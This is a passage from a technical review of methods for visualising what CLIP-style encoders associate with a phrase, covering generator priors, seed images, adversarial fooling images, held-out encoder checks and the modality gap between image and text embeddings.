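where $p_G$ is the generator's prior and $\beta$ determines how strongly the score counts. For two images $a$ and $b$ with cosines $c_a$ and $c_b$, the odds are then

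$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\frac{p_G(a)}{p_G(b)}\;e^{\beta(c_a-c_b)}$$

Suppose the generator draws a mower on grass nine times as often as a mower in a garage, while the encoder scores the garage 0.02 higher. With $\beta=100$, this difference in score multiplies the odds of grass by $e^{-2}\approx0.14$, reducing them from 9 to about 1.2. Grass therefore still appears in 55 per cent of the images, despite its lower score. The results of token optimisation also depend on the generator's frequencies and the encoder's scores, though they do not follow this formula exactly.

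If the generator's prior is the problem, more runs help because some will produce a garage, which the encoder will score higher, but they won't help if garages are outside the generator's range.

Gao and colleagues separated the effect of the decoder's range from the effect of which tokens the search tries. They used the same decoder in every condition, so its range never changed, and varied the candidate tokens for the beam search. The test set had 180 prompts, each describing one or two objects. When the candidates came evenly from the whole codebook, the search produced the right object for 79 per cent of the one-object prompts, but both objects for only 32 per cent of the two-object prompts. When the candidates came from a model conditioned on the prompt, the figures were 100 and 81 per cent.

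The decoder could therefore produce a fitting image for at least 81 per cent of the two-object prompts, but the search with uniformly sampled candidates failed to find most of these images. That search tried only a tenth of the codebook at each step, so a more thorough search might have done better. Using a model to suggest likely tokens without giving it the prompt hardly helped, with success rates of 85 and 33 per cent. The model that was given the prompt succeeded on 97 and 48 per cent of the prompts even without any search, which means much of the content came from that model, not the scorer.

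### Phrases the generator cannot illustrate

The generator's range matters most when the phrase describes something missing from its training data. Lao Beyer and colleagues used a TiTok tokenizer trained only on ImageNet, and one of their prompts was for an astronaut riding a horse in a forest, with a river and water lilies in front. They report that prompts with subjects missing from ImageNet can produce inaccurate images, some more plausible than others.

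CLIP's training data presumably included many astronauts, but the decoder probably can't produce the recognisable picture that CLIP would score highest. The optimiser then returns the best substitute it can find. If the rider in the optimised image wore a ski suit, someone might conclude that CLIP associates astronauts with skiing, when a ski suit was merely the closest thing the decoder could produce.

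A tokenizer comes with its own encoder, which makes it easy to check whether a scene is within the decoder's range. One can convert a photograph of an astronaut on a horse into tokens and decode them again. If the astronaut disappears or turns into something else, the scene is probably outside the range. If the astronaut is still there and the reconstruction has a higher CLIP score than the optimised image, the decoder can produce a better match than the optimiser found.

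A generator can be useful for subjects it was not trained on. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, to study a classifier trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. The pictures were recognisable scenes, but those made for a network trained to recognise human activities in video were less sharp. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the photographs in the two datasets may be too different, or that the network's architecture may be too different from the one the generator had learned to invert. They also found that the generator drew human and animal faces poorly when they studied neurons inside the network. This weakness would particularly affect a study of what an encoder associates with people.

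### Compression makes better pictures and lower scores

Lao Beyer and colleagues tested how the choice of tokenizer affects the result. They kept CLIP as the guiding encoder and used SigLIP as the held-out encoder. Their SigLIP figures are apparently the inputs to its sigmoid, so a positive number means a match is more likely than not.

| Generator | FID | Inception Score | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
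| 32 tokens, codebook of 4,096 | 15.1 | 160 | 0.39 | 2.53 |
| 64 tokens, codebook of 4,096 | 16.3 | 135 | 0.40 | 2.77 |
| 64 tokens, codebook of 8,192 | 18.6 | 106 | 0.40 | 2.07 |
| 128 tokens, codebook of 8,192 | 22.3 | 92 | 0.42 | 2.39 |
| 32 tokens, quantisation skipped | 17.1 | 127 | 0.43 | 3.05 |
| 32 continuous tokens | 33.2 | 93 | 0.46 | 3.05 |
| Two-dimensional grid | 34.3 | 73 | 0.44 | 2.42 |

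FID rises from 15.1 with 32 tokens to 22.3 with 128, but the 32-token model also has a larger encoder than the others and a smaller codebook than most of them. The cleanest comparison is between the 64-token and 128-token models with 8,192 codebook entries, whose networks are the same size. Doubling the number of tokens raised FID from 18.6 to 22.3 and lowered the Inception Score from 106 to 92. Lao Beyer and colleagues ran each of the four codebook models for the number of iterations that gave it the best FID.

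Skipping quantisation is informative because it leaves the decoder unchanged and only widens the range of images it can produce. Every codebook entry is also a permitted continuous vector, so all the old images remain available and the best attainable score cannot fall. The average CLIP score rose from 0.39 to 0.43, but the pictures got worse, with FID rising to 17.1. The 32 continuous tokens, with an FID of 33.2, come from a separate tokenizer trained without a codebook.

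The two-dimensional grid belongs to the older tokenizer whose decoder TiTok uses for its final stage. Apart from differences due to some later fine-tuning, it can therefore produce every image that TiTok can, and many more. With this extra freedom, the CLIP score rose to 0.44, but FID worsened to 34.3.

All six alternatives have a higher CLIP score than the standard 32-token model but a worse FID, so choosing a generator by CLIP score would put the standard model last. Three of the six (the 64-token model with the smaller codebook, the model without quantisation and the one with continuous tokens) also have a higher SigLIP score, so using a held-out encoder does not solve the problem. Lao Beyer and colleagues suggest that quantisation stops the optimiser from finding adversarial images. Some of the extra score may also come from real but exaggerated signs of the subject, which could raise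 the scores of both encoders because they are trained in similar ways.

Encoder scores can therefore show that the optimiser worked, but they are a poor guide to whether the result looks like a photograph of the subject. An image's score also depends on how much freedom the generator allowed, so comparing scores from different generators is a misleading way to compare the strength of associations. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that the activation of a neuron in a classifier did not correlate with how recognisable its picture was.

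FID favours generators that can draw little besides images like ImageNet photographs, because the real photographs in this comparison come from ImageNet. If an encoder associated "a dragon" with book illustrations, faithful pictures of that association would have a poor FID. Restricting the generator's range improves the photographs, but the generator then determines more of what they show.

### How a seed image supplies part of the answer

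Lao Beyer and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the seed image. The table gives the average scores of the images before and after optimisation. "Top 1 per cent" means the seed was chosen at random from the 1 per cent that CLIP scores highest for the prompt.

| Choice of seed | CLIP before | CLIP after | SigLIP before | SigLIP after | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.36 | −16.2 | −0.3 | 20.7 |
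| Top 1 per cent of 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.39 | −6.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| Top 1 per cent of 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −7.0 | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| Top 1 per cent of 500 | 0.25 | 0.39 | −7.0 | 2.5 | 16.6 |
| Best match of 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.40 | −1.3 | 3.5 | 21.2 |

A random photograph has a CLIP score of 0.12, and the final images in the standard setting reach 0.39. Choosing the seed from the top 1 per cent of 1,000 photographs raises the starting score to 0.24, which is 44 per cent of the total increase. With the single best match, the choice of seed accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Before optimisation, these seeds have a SigLIP score of −1.3, not far below the −0.3 that random photographs reach after 300 iterations.

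The team's choice of photographs makes this effect stronger. They took an equal number from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a pool of 1,000 contains one photograph from each. For the prompt "a photo of a lawn mower", the best match will often be the one photograph labelled as a lawn mower. If that mower stands on grass, the grass is in the picture from the start, and optimisation pushes towards removing it only if that raises the score.

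Choosing a seed therefore brings back the problem that generating images was supposed to solve. CLIP scores the whole photograph, so we can't tell whether the mower, the grass or both produced the high score. The grass also reflects where people photograph lawn mowers. Repeating the run doesn't help if every run starts from the same photograph. This lack of variety probably also explains why the best-match seeds have a worse FID than the top 1 per cent, despite scoring higher with both encoders.

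Random tokens avoid this problem with little drawback. With the basic algorithm, they had a SigLIP score of 1.68, compared with 2.53 for seeds from the top 1 per cent. Adding token noise, a penalty on large tokens and 100 more iterations raised the random tokens' score to 2.54. The chosen seeds scored 2.07 with the same noise and penalty but without the extra iterations.

Using random tokens removes the photograph but not the decoder's prior. The team chose the spread of the random numbers for image quality, so it too is adjusted to what the decoder draws well.

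### Replacing the generator with a preference for smooth changes

Optimising the pixels directly, without the generator, is one way to find out what the encoder contributes. Without restrictions, this produces patterns that look like noise. Researchers have found two ways to get recognisable pictures, and each replaces the generator's prior with a different one.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 × 224 pixels:

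$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a layer of $r\times r$ pixels, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps the brightness values between 0 and 1. The program optimises all the layers at once.

A two-pixel image shows why this helps. Suppose a coarse layer adds the same value $a$ to both pixels and a fine layer adds a separate value to each, so that the pixels are $a+b_1$ and $a+b_2$. If the encoder's gradient is $(1, 1)$, meaning that both pixels should get brighter, the gradient for $a$ is 2 and those for $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 1. A step of size $\eta$ then brightens each pixel by $3\eta$. If the gradient is $(1, -1)$, the two contributions to $a$ cancel, and each pixel changes by only $\eta$. Broad changes therefore happen faster than fine ones, and the difference is much larger with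 layers at many resolutions.

This method hardly limits the possible images, because the finest layer alone can produce almost any image of that size. The adversarial patterns can therefore still appear, and they may still get the highest scores. *Feature Visualization* explains that, for similar techniques, changing how a program represents the image affects which local maximum it reaches but not which maxima exist.

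Fort and Whitaker took 100 plain gradient steps and averaged the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image. They used three CLIP models at once, though they found one was enough. Optimising raw pixels alone gave adversarial patterns. Adding the altered copies and extra models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave coherent pictures. These pictures also had a mix of coarse and fine detail like that of photographs, in that their power fell roughly as the inverse square of the spatial frequency.

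Four runs for a volcanic eruption in Iceland all produced a plume and a surrounding landscape, but the details differed. No generator trained on photographs of volcanoes was used, so this content must come largely from the CLIP models. The evidence is a selection of pictures with no measurements of quality, but it is enough to show that such encoders contain a good deal of information about what scenes look like.

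The published pictures are less suitable for judging what CLIP associates with a prompt, because Fort and Whitaker added other phrases to the target. To stop CLIP from spelling out the prompt in the image, they subtracted 0.3 or 0.6 times the score for "Optical Character Recognition". For some pictures, they added a phrase about computer rendering and volumetric lighting, so a dramatic sky could come from that phrase instead of the prompt. They also found that some CLIP models produced particularly bad images for no obvious reason, so a poor picture does not show that an encoder lacks the association.

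### Making the encoder itself robust

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, changed the encoder instead of the way the program builds the image. They continued training CLIP's image network on photographs with small distortions, chosen to make the match with the caption as poor as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,t)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le1.5}\ L\big(V_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(t)\big)$$

The inner step finds the distortion $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the image network to lower that loss. The text network stays frozen. The limit of 1.5 on the size of $\delta$ allows an average change of about 1/255 of the brightness scale per value, which is too small for people to notice. After this training, faint patterns have less effect on the score, so the optimiser has to make visible changes to raise it.

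The improvement was clearest when a program that draws with curves replaced the generator. Ganz and Elad made 100 drawings from 100 prompts without random crops or other alterations, then used a held-out encoder to match each drawing to its prompt. The match was correct for 1 per cent of drawings made with ordinary CLIP, no better than chance, and 32 per cent of those made with CLIPAG. When the program used altered copies, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent, so CLIPAG lost much of its advantage. With a different held-out encoder, the difference was still large, at 31 per cent for CLIP and 52 per cent for CLIPAG.

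Ganz and Elad also optimised pixels directly. Their program generates blurry blobs of colour from a simple statistical model of 16 × 16-pixel photographs, then uses CLIP to select the best match for the prompt as the starting image. This starting image is a much weaker version of a seed image because it contains no recognisable objects, but it still supplies a layout and a colour scheme. They also got meaningful pictures from random noise, which is the safer starting point for studying associations.

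On 100 captions, the average score from a held-out encoder (cosine similarity times 100) was 33.4 for the VQGAN generator with ordinary CLIP, 34.3 for VQGAN with CLIPAG, and 36.8 for CLIPAG without a generator. On 30,000 captions, CLIPAG without a generator had an FID of 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. As with the tokenizers, more freedom gave higher encoder scores and less realistic pictures. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes CLIPAG's results as often unrealistic and heavily dependent on altered copies of the image.

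The unrealistic features may still be informative. Ganz and Elad found that CLIPAG often produced cartoonish pictures, perhaps because of words such as "magical" in the prompts, and sometimes wrote caption words such as "fiesta" or "tower" into the image. A generator trained on ImageNet would probably hide both tendencies, since it mostly produces photographic images and 32 tokens leave little room for legible writing. But some of the style depends on the encoder's architecture. In their tests, a convolutional network gave more saturated colours than the transformers.

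CLIPAG's pictures are also evidence about a different encoder from the one Radford and colleagues trained. CLIPAG trained the image network further on captioned images from four collections, which changed its weights and may have changed its associations. Direct Ascent Synthesis leaves the encoder unchanged, so it is better for studying an existing model.

### Controls for the generator's share

The most direct control is to swap the generator while keeping the encoder, the phrase and the settings the same. If grass appears with several generators trained on different photographs, it is less likely to come from any one generator. In the example above, a generator that draws grass and garages equally often would lower the share of images with grass from 55 to 12 per cent.

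In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues studied the same classifier with different generators, which were trained to rebuild photographs from different layers of a network. The early-layer generators produced repeated fragments of the object, while the later-layer ones produced a coherent whole. Someone who had used only the early-layer generators might have concluded that the classifier is insensitive to how many objects there are and how their parts fit together.

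Lao Beyer and colleagues compared several tokenizers, and Ganz and Elad compared VQGAN with no generator, but both measured image quality rather than how often particular details appeared. Swapping one ImageNet tokenizer for another would also be a weak test of whether the grass comes from the generator, because both tokenizers may have learned it from the same photographs. A better test would use both a generator trained on other data and a method that has no generator, such as Direct Ascent Synthesis.

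Another control is to decode random tokens without any encoder and count what appears. Bau and colleagues did this for GANs by labelling the objects in 10,000 images, though they were looking for what the GANs left out. Gao and colleagues decoded individual first tokens of FlexTok, but they selected the tokens and did not count how often each subject occurs. Lao Beyer and colleagues do not report such a count for TiTok. Random TiTok tokens may also decode into images unlike those the optimiser produces, which would make the count a poor baseline.

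Optimising towards a neutral phrase avoids this difficulty because the images go through the same procedure. The phrase could be "a photo" or an empty text, run with the same settings and random starts. Neither is completely neutral, since the text network gives each a definite embedding, so it would be sensible to use several phrases. If a neutral phrase scored grass and garages equally in the example, grass would appear nine times as often as a garage. With "a lawn mower", the ratio falls to 1.2, which correctly suggests that the encoder scores grass lower than a garage for this phrase, even though most of the images show grass. Lao Beyer and colleagues, Fort and Whitaker, and Ganz and Elad do not report such a run.

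Images generated from random tokens or a neutral phrase show how often the generator draws grass in general, but they usually contain no lawn mower, so they cannot show whether it draws grass particularly often around mowers. To test whether the encoder prefers grass, one can optimise an image towards "a lawn mower in a garage", score it against the plain phrase "a lawn mower", and compare its score with those of the images with mowers on grass. If people recognise the mower equally well in both settings and the garage image scores as high, the encoder has no preference for grass, and grass must be common in the original images for another reason.

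Lao Beyer and colleagues have done the first half of this test for other subjects. They used steering to produce images of a lighthouse in a desert, a wallaby on a highway and a turtle on a road. These images show that TiTok's decoder can at least sometimes separate a subject from its usual surroundings. They did not score the images against plain phrases such as "a photo of a lighthouse", which would take only one more pass through CLIP per image.

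## What a high similarity score means

The garage test compares the scores of two images, so it assumes that the higher-scoring image is the better match in meaning (premise 2). This assumption can fail most obviously with adversarial images, which score high without showing anything people recognise. It can also fail with recognisable images, because optimised images often score higher than photographs of the same subject, and the highest-scoring image may be quite untypical of that subject.

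### Adversarial images and the held-out encoder

Lao Beyer and colleagues made adversarial images for comparison with token optimisation. They changed pixels directly, without a generator, to raise the CLIP score, and then scored the results with SigLIP, which was not used in the optimisation.

| Images | CLIP cosine | SigLIP logit | SigLIP probability | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs paired with random prompts | 0.12 | −16.2 | 0.00000009 | 293 |
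| After optimising pixels | 0.59 | −14.4 | 0.0000006 | 2 |
| After optimising TiTok's tokens | 0.36 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 75 |

The SigLIP figures must be logits, the inputs to SigLIP's sigmoid, although the paper calls them similarities. Some are below −1, which is impossible for a cosine. The sigmoid converts −0.3, for example, into a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.3})\approx0.43$. The table gives the probability for a pair with the average logit, which may differ from the average probability over all pairs.

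Changing the pixels worked much better than token optimisation when judged by CLIP, but hardly worked when judged by SigLIP. Pixel optimisation multiplied SigLIP's odds of a match by about 6, while token optimisation multiplied them by about 8 million. Even after pixel optimisation, SigLIP's probability of a match was about fifty times lower than the share of true pairs in a batch of 32,768. The pictures' Inception Score of 2, close to the minimum of 1, shows that an ordinary image classifier could recognise little in them either.

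CLIP's training does nothing to prevent such images. The loss depended only on how CLIP scored pictures that people had put online, so a pattern that no one would ever publish can get any score. Which of these patterns score high depends on the details of the weights, so a separately trained encoder usually won't respond to the same ones. But both encoders should score the picture highly if it really shows a lawn mower. This is why Lao Beyer and colleagues consider it critical to report SigLIP scores as well.

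Token optimisation from random tokens passes this check at its best settings, where the average SigLIP logit of 2.54 corresponds to a probability of 93 per cent. This is good evidence that the pictures usually contain the subject, but much weaker evidence about the details. If the phrase describes a mower on grass, for example, a picture of a mower without the grass might pass just as easily.

A held-out encoder can share a weakness with the guiding encoder. For example, both may give a high score to an image with the words "lawn mower" written across it. The check also loses its value if someone uses the held-out score to choose settings or select the best images, because the held-out encoder then influences the result.

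### One image that matches many phrases

A generator trained on photographs does not rule out adversarial images. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP would match with many unrelated phrases at once. For a set of phrases $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they maximised the lowest of the cosines:

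$$\max_x\ \min_k\ \cos\big(V(x),\,T(p_k)\big)$$

Using the minimum instead of the average prevents the search from neglecting some phrases. The first set of phrases consisted of the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, such as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The paintings had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles and at most 0.20 with the others. An image of random noise had cosines of up to 0.18.

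Freiberger and colleagues searched for fooling images in three ways. They optimised pixels from a random start, made small changes to an existing picture, and searched the latent space of a generator. The generator was the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns a grid of continuous numbers into an image. They searched its latent space without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that proposed about 31 candidates per round for 18,000 rounds and used their CLIP scores to choose the next ones. They repeated all three searches with 25 ImageNet categories and another CLIP model, and counted how many real photographs of each category scored lower than the fooling image.

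| Search | Cosine with the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 target categories | Photographs outscored, 975 other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, random start | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Pixels, small changes to a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Latent space of a generator | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 74.0% |

The image from the generator's latent space had the lowest scores of the three, but it still scored at least as high as each painting on that painting's title. It also outscored nearly all photographs of the target categories. Using the generator therefore made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

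TiTok's decoder leaves much less room for such images because its input is only 384 bits, whereas the search for the paintings could vary 7,056 continuous numbers. But nobody has shown that it cannot produce fooling images. Lao Beyer and colleagues optimised for one phrase at a time and did not look for an image that matches many phrases.

Scoring each optimised image against unrelated phrases is a quick check. If an image made for "a lawn mower" scores 0.40 for that phrase and 0.38 for both "a violin" and "a bowl of soup", the high score is weak evidence of a match with lawn mowers in particular. If the other scores are near 0.12, the average for random pairs, the match is at least specific to the phrase.

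Fooling images aren't entirely arbitrary. Freiberger and colleagues optimised images for half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". The images scored almost as high for most of the terms the researchers had left out. An image can therefore reflect how the encoder groups related words even when people see nothing related to those words in it. A high score gives some information about the encoder, but it doesn't justify interpreting what people think they see in the picture.

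The researchers also found that the information that produced the high scores was spread over the whole image, so covering or cropping part of it weakened the effect. This helps explain why averaging over random crops improves token optimisation, because an adversarial pattern has to survive every crop to raise the average score.

SigLIP and BLIP, another model trained on captioned images, were also vulnerable when the search targeted them directly. A CLIP model with a convolutional image network was somewhat less vulnerable. SigLIP is therefore useful as a held-out encoder because the optimiser has no access to it. If SigLIP guided the search, the check would need a different network.

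Later studies confirmed that one image can match many phrases. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) tested 100 images on several encoders, with each image optimised for only 100 random captions. The images came up in searches for many irrelevant captions. Ordinary collections contain "hubs", items that turn up in unusually many searches, but the optimised images turned up far more often.

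*FoCLIP* (2025) offers another simple test, which is to turn an image grey and see how far its CLIP score falls. Scores fell by an average of 63.2 per cent for optimised images and 8.5 per cent for the originals. A detector based on this difference was up to 91 per cent accurate. The same test would take seconds on token-optimised images. Colour can be part of an association, though, so a fair comparison would use photographs of the same subject, such as green lawns with red mowers.

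### The distance between images and their captions

The modality gap affects ordinary photographs as well as adversarial images. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Mind the Gap* with 5,000 photographs and captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. CLIP's average image embedding and average text embedding were 0.82 apart. The largest possible distance is 2, because every embedding has length 1.

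They also found that each half of CLIP uses only a narrow cone of the shared space. The average cosine between the embeddings of two photographs was 0.47, and between two captions it was 0.51. From these figures one can estimate the average cosine between a photograph and a random caption. Let $\mu_V$ and $\mu_T$ be the averages of the image and text embeddings. The average cosine between two images is almost exactly $\lVert\mu_V\rVert^2$, and likewise for texts, so

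$$\lVert\mu_V-\mu_T\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_V\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2-2\,\mu_V\cdot\mu_T$$

$$0.82^2\approx0.47+0.51-2\,\mu_V\cdot\mu_T$$

This gives $\mu_V\cdot\mu_T\approx0.15$, close to the 0.12 that Lao Beyer and colleagues measured for random pairs. A photograph and a well-fitting caption typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. A caption's embedding is therefore usually closer to an unrelated caption's embedding than to its own photograph's.

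Small adversarial changes to an image can move its embedding a long way. Freiberger and colleagues changed the pixels of a picture by at most 15 of 255 brightness levels, and it still looked much the same, apart from some unnatural patterns. But the cosine between its embedding and the original's was only 0.29. The average between unrelated photographs is higher, at 0.47, although the two measurements may come from different CLIP models.

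### Explanations of the gap

Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. Liang and colleagues trace it partly to the networks' random initial weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights produce different cones. During training, the loss keeps the cones apart.

To separate the two influences, they trained one CLIP model from an ordinary start and another after rotating its text embeddings onto its image embeddings. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second. The loss can therefore open a gap by itself, but the starting point affects its size. Further training with the scale factor in the loss set to 10 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap, while factors from 20 to 100 did not.

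Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, concluded that the gap between image and text embeddings comes mainly from an imbalance of information, since captions mention far less than photographs contain. They tested this by varying how many attributes the captions mentioned while leaving the images unchanged. The image network has no access to the caption, so it does best by encoding what captions usually name, which is mostly objects. The team also found that a gap emerged when training started without one.

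Other papers look for the cause of the gap in the training loss itself. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removes several suspected causes in an idealised experiment and still finds a gap after contrastive training. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), the gap arises because embeddings vary in only some of the available dimensions, a problem called dimension collapse. The paper finds no direct effect of the cones or the scale factor, and suggests that incomplete captions contribute to the gap by causing the collapse.

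In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) obtained a gap without dimension collapse. They simulated two tight, separate clusters of points, one for images and one for texts, and trained the points directly. At first, the points within each cluster stopped differing in the direction of the gap. Moving along this direction then could not help distinguish right pairs from wrong ones, so the gradient in that direction vanished. Training then aligned the two clusters in every other direction. The loss approached zero even though the clusters never met, because each point only had to be closer to its partner than to the other candidates.

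*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) also attributes the modality gap to the contrastive loss when that loss is used to train two separate networks, and rules out initialisation, the data and the scale factor as causes. It proposes adding mismatched pairs of two images or two texts during training, so that the loss also pushes images away from other images and texts away from other texts.

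If the gap is a constant offset, subtracting it should solve the problem for token optimisation. If the gap exists because captions leave things out, no subtraction can solve the problem completely, because the phrase does not determine what the rest of the picture should contain.

### Beyond what photographs reach

When Lao Beyer and colleagues started from the best-matching photographs, token optimisation raised the average CLIP cosine from 0.31 to 0.40. The photographs had also passed through TiTok, so both sets of images came from the same decoder. With CLIP's scale factor at its cap of 100, a 0.09 lead gives odds of $e^9$, or about 8,000 to 1, in favour of the optimised image.

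The SigLIP logit also rose, from −1.3 to 3.5 (an increase in probability from 21 to 97 per cent), and the Inception Score rose from 243 to 281. These optimised images are very different from the adversarial ones, which had an Inception Score of 2. On average, all three networks responded more strongly to the optimised images than to the best photographs available, which suggests that they show the subject in a purer or more exaggerated form.

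An example with three coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate measures how strongly an image shows a lawn mower. The second describes the setting, with positive values for a garden and negative values for a garage. The third represents the modality gap and is 0.9 for every photograph and 0 for every text. Half of the mower photographs show a garden and half show a garage, so a text embedding that has to fit both has a second coordinate of 0. The embedding of "a lawn mower" is therefore $(1,0,0)$, and its cosine with an image is the image's first coordinate.

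| Image | Embedding | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting the image mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph, garden | (0.31, 0.31, 0.90) | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Typical photograph, garage | (0.31, −0.31, 0.90) | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Mower with a hint of garden | (0.40, 0.17, 0.90) | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Garden image with a shifted third coordinate | (0.40, 0.31, 0.86) | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Mower with no setting | (0.44, 0, 0.90) | 0.44 | 1.00 |
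| Adversarial image | (0.59, 0, 0.81) | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Among images with the same third coordinate as a photograph, the one nearest to the text shows a mower with no setting, although every typical photograph has one. The nearest image resembles an average of photographs taken in different settings, such as a garden and a garage, so it shows neither.

An image can reach a cosine of 0.40 by showing more mower and less garden, which people would notice, or by keeping the garden and changing the third coordinate, which no photograph does. You can't tell which happened from the score alone. In this example, any score above 0.44 requires leaving the region of photographs, and the same is probably true of the 0.59 that pixel optimisation reached.

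The encoder in the example has learned that mowers appear in gardens and garages, but the optimised image shows neither. If a detail is missing from the image, that is therefore weak evidence that the encoder does not associate it with the phrase.

If gardens were more common than garages, the text embedding would lean towards gardens. If the phrase's embedding is $(0.95,\ 0.31,\ 0)$, the best image in the region of photographs is $(0.41,\ 0.14,\ 0.90)$. This image shows some garden, but less than half as much as a typical garden photograph. Grass in the optimised image would then be evidence of a real association, but we could not use the amount of grass to estimate how common grass is in photographs of mowers.

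### Subtracting the means

The simplest correction is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. The last column of the table shows the example's cosines after this correction, with an average image embedding of $(0,0,0.9)$ and an average text embedding of zero. The mower with no setting now scores highest, ahead of the adversarial image. The correction has removed the advantage of leaving the region of photographs, but the best image still has no garden or garage.

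Subtracting the text mean has another useful effect. For an image embedding $v$, a phrase embedding $t$ and $n$ reference phrases with embeddings $t_j$,

$$v\cdot(t-\mu_T)=v\cdot t-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v\cdot t_j$$

This measures how much better the image fits the target phrase than it fits the average phrase, so an image that scores high for every phrase gets no advantage from that.

Freiberger and colleagues tested a partial version, which moved the image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the gap each. The generator's fooling image had outscored 97.9 per cent of photographs in the target categories, but after the shift it outscored only 1.3 per cent. When they searched again with the shift in place, they found a new image that outscored 38.6 per cent. Optimising pixels raised this to 63.2 per cent. The shift therefore works better as a check on finished images than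 as protection during optimisation, when the search can adapt to it.

In theory, the correction should leave the ranking of ordinary images unchanged. Chowers and colleagues proved that moving a set of embeddings in a direction perpendicular to all the differences among them does not change which of them is nearest to a given point. In CLIP, the gap is only approximately perpendicular to these differences, so they first remove the part of the gap that is not perpendicular. On real encoders, closing the gap left accuracy unchanged and made the answers less sensitive to noise in the embeddings and to rephrased texts.

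The proof applies only if all the candidate images lie in the region the correction assumes. Token optimisation can produce images outside that region, so the correction can change the winner in the example.

A single shift also assumes that images and texts are arranged in similar ways within their regions. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by taking the average embedding of each category and ranking the other categories by their distance from it, once for images and once for texts. For three sets of 100 ImageNet categories, about half of all pairs of neighbours came in the opposite order in the two rankings, as would happen if the rankings were unrelated. They see this as one reason simple shifts close the gap without improving performance.

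Whether a smaller gap helps depends on the task. Liang and colleagues varied the size of CLIP's gap and found that narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent, while widening it raised accuracy on a set of small photographs from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent. They did not recommend closing the gap in general.

### Predicting an image embedding from the text

A second approach replaces the text embedding with an image embedding that could plausibly belong to the phrase. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), does this with an additional network, called the prior, which is trained to generate a CLIP image embedding from a caption. A decoder then turns that embedding into a picture. The prior can generate different embeddings for the same phrase, so in the example one run could lead to a typical garden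 photograph and the next to a typical garage photograph.

An image embedding predicted by a prior would be a good target for token optimisation if the aim were a realistic image. But the prior has to learn which image embeddings go with which captions from captioned pictures of its own. If most of the mowers in those pictures stand on lawns, it will usually predict the embedding of a mower on a lawn. The grass in the resulting image might then come from the prior's training data instead of the encoder, so using the prior to support premise 2 would undermine premise 1.

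Some generators work without this step, so the gap is not always an obstacle to generation. The DALL-E 2 paper cites earlier models that were trained to generate images from CLIP image embeddings and could still produce suitable pictures from text embeddings.

### Rotating the target

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, use a simpler conversion. For each prompt, their program finds the 256 captions with the most similar text embeddings in a collection of captioned pictures. It puts these embeddings into the columns of a matrix $E_T$, and those of the corresponding pictures into $E_I$. It then solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the rotation (or reflection) that best maps one set of points onto another:

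$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\ \lVert RE_T-E_I\rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all coordinates. The singular value decomposition $E_IE_T^\top=U\Sigma W^\top$ splits the matrix into two rotations and a stretching, and the solution is $R=UW^\top$. The program uses $Rt$ as the target instead of the text embedding $t$.

A rotation preserves all distances and angles between the captions, so the method assumes that nearby captions and their pictures have roughly the same arrangement, apart from orientation. The results of Schrodi and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption for whole categories, though it may hold better among close neighbours.

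The fit also leaves the rotation partly undetermined, because the CLIP model in these experiments has 512 dimensions and 256 captions can span at most half of them. Any part of the phrase's embedding that lies in the remaining directions may end up in an arbitrary place. The neighbouring pictures can also add content. If most pictures with captions like "a lawn mower" contain grass, the rotation is likely to move the target towards grass.

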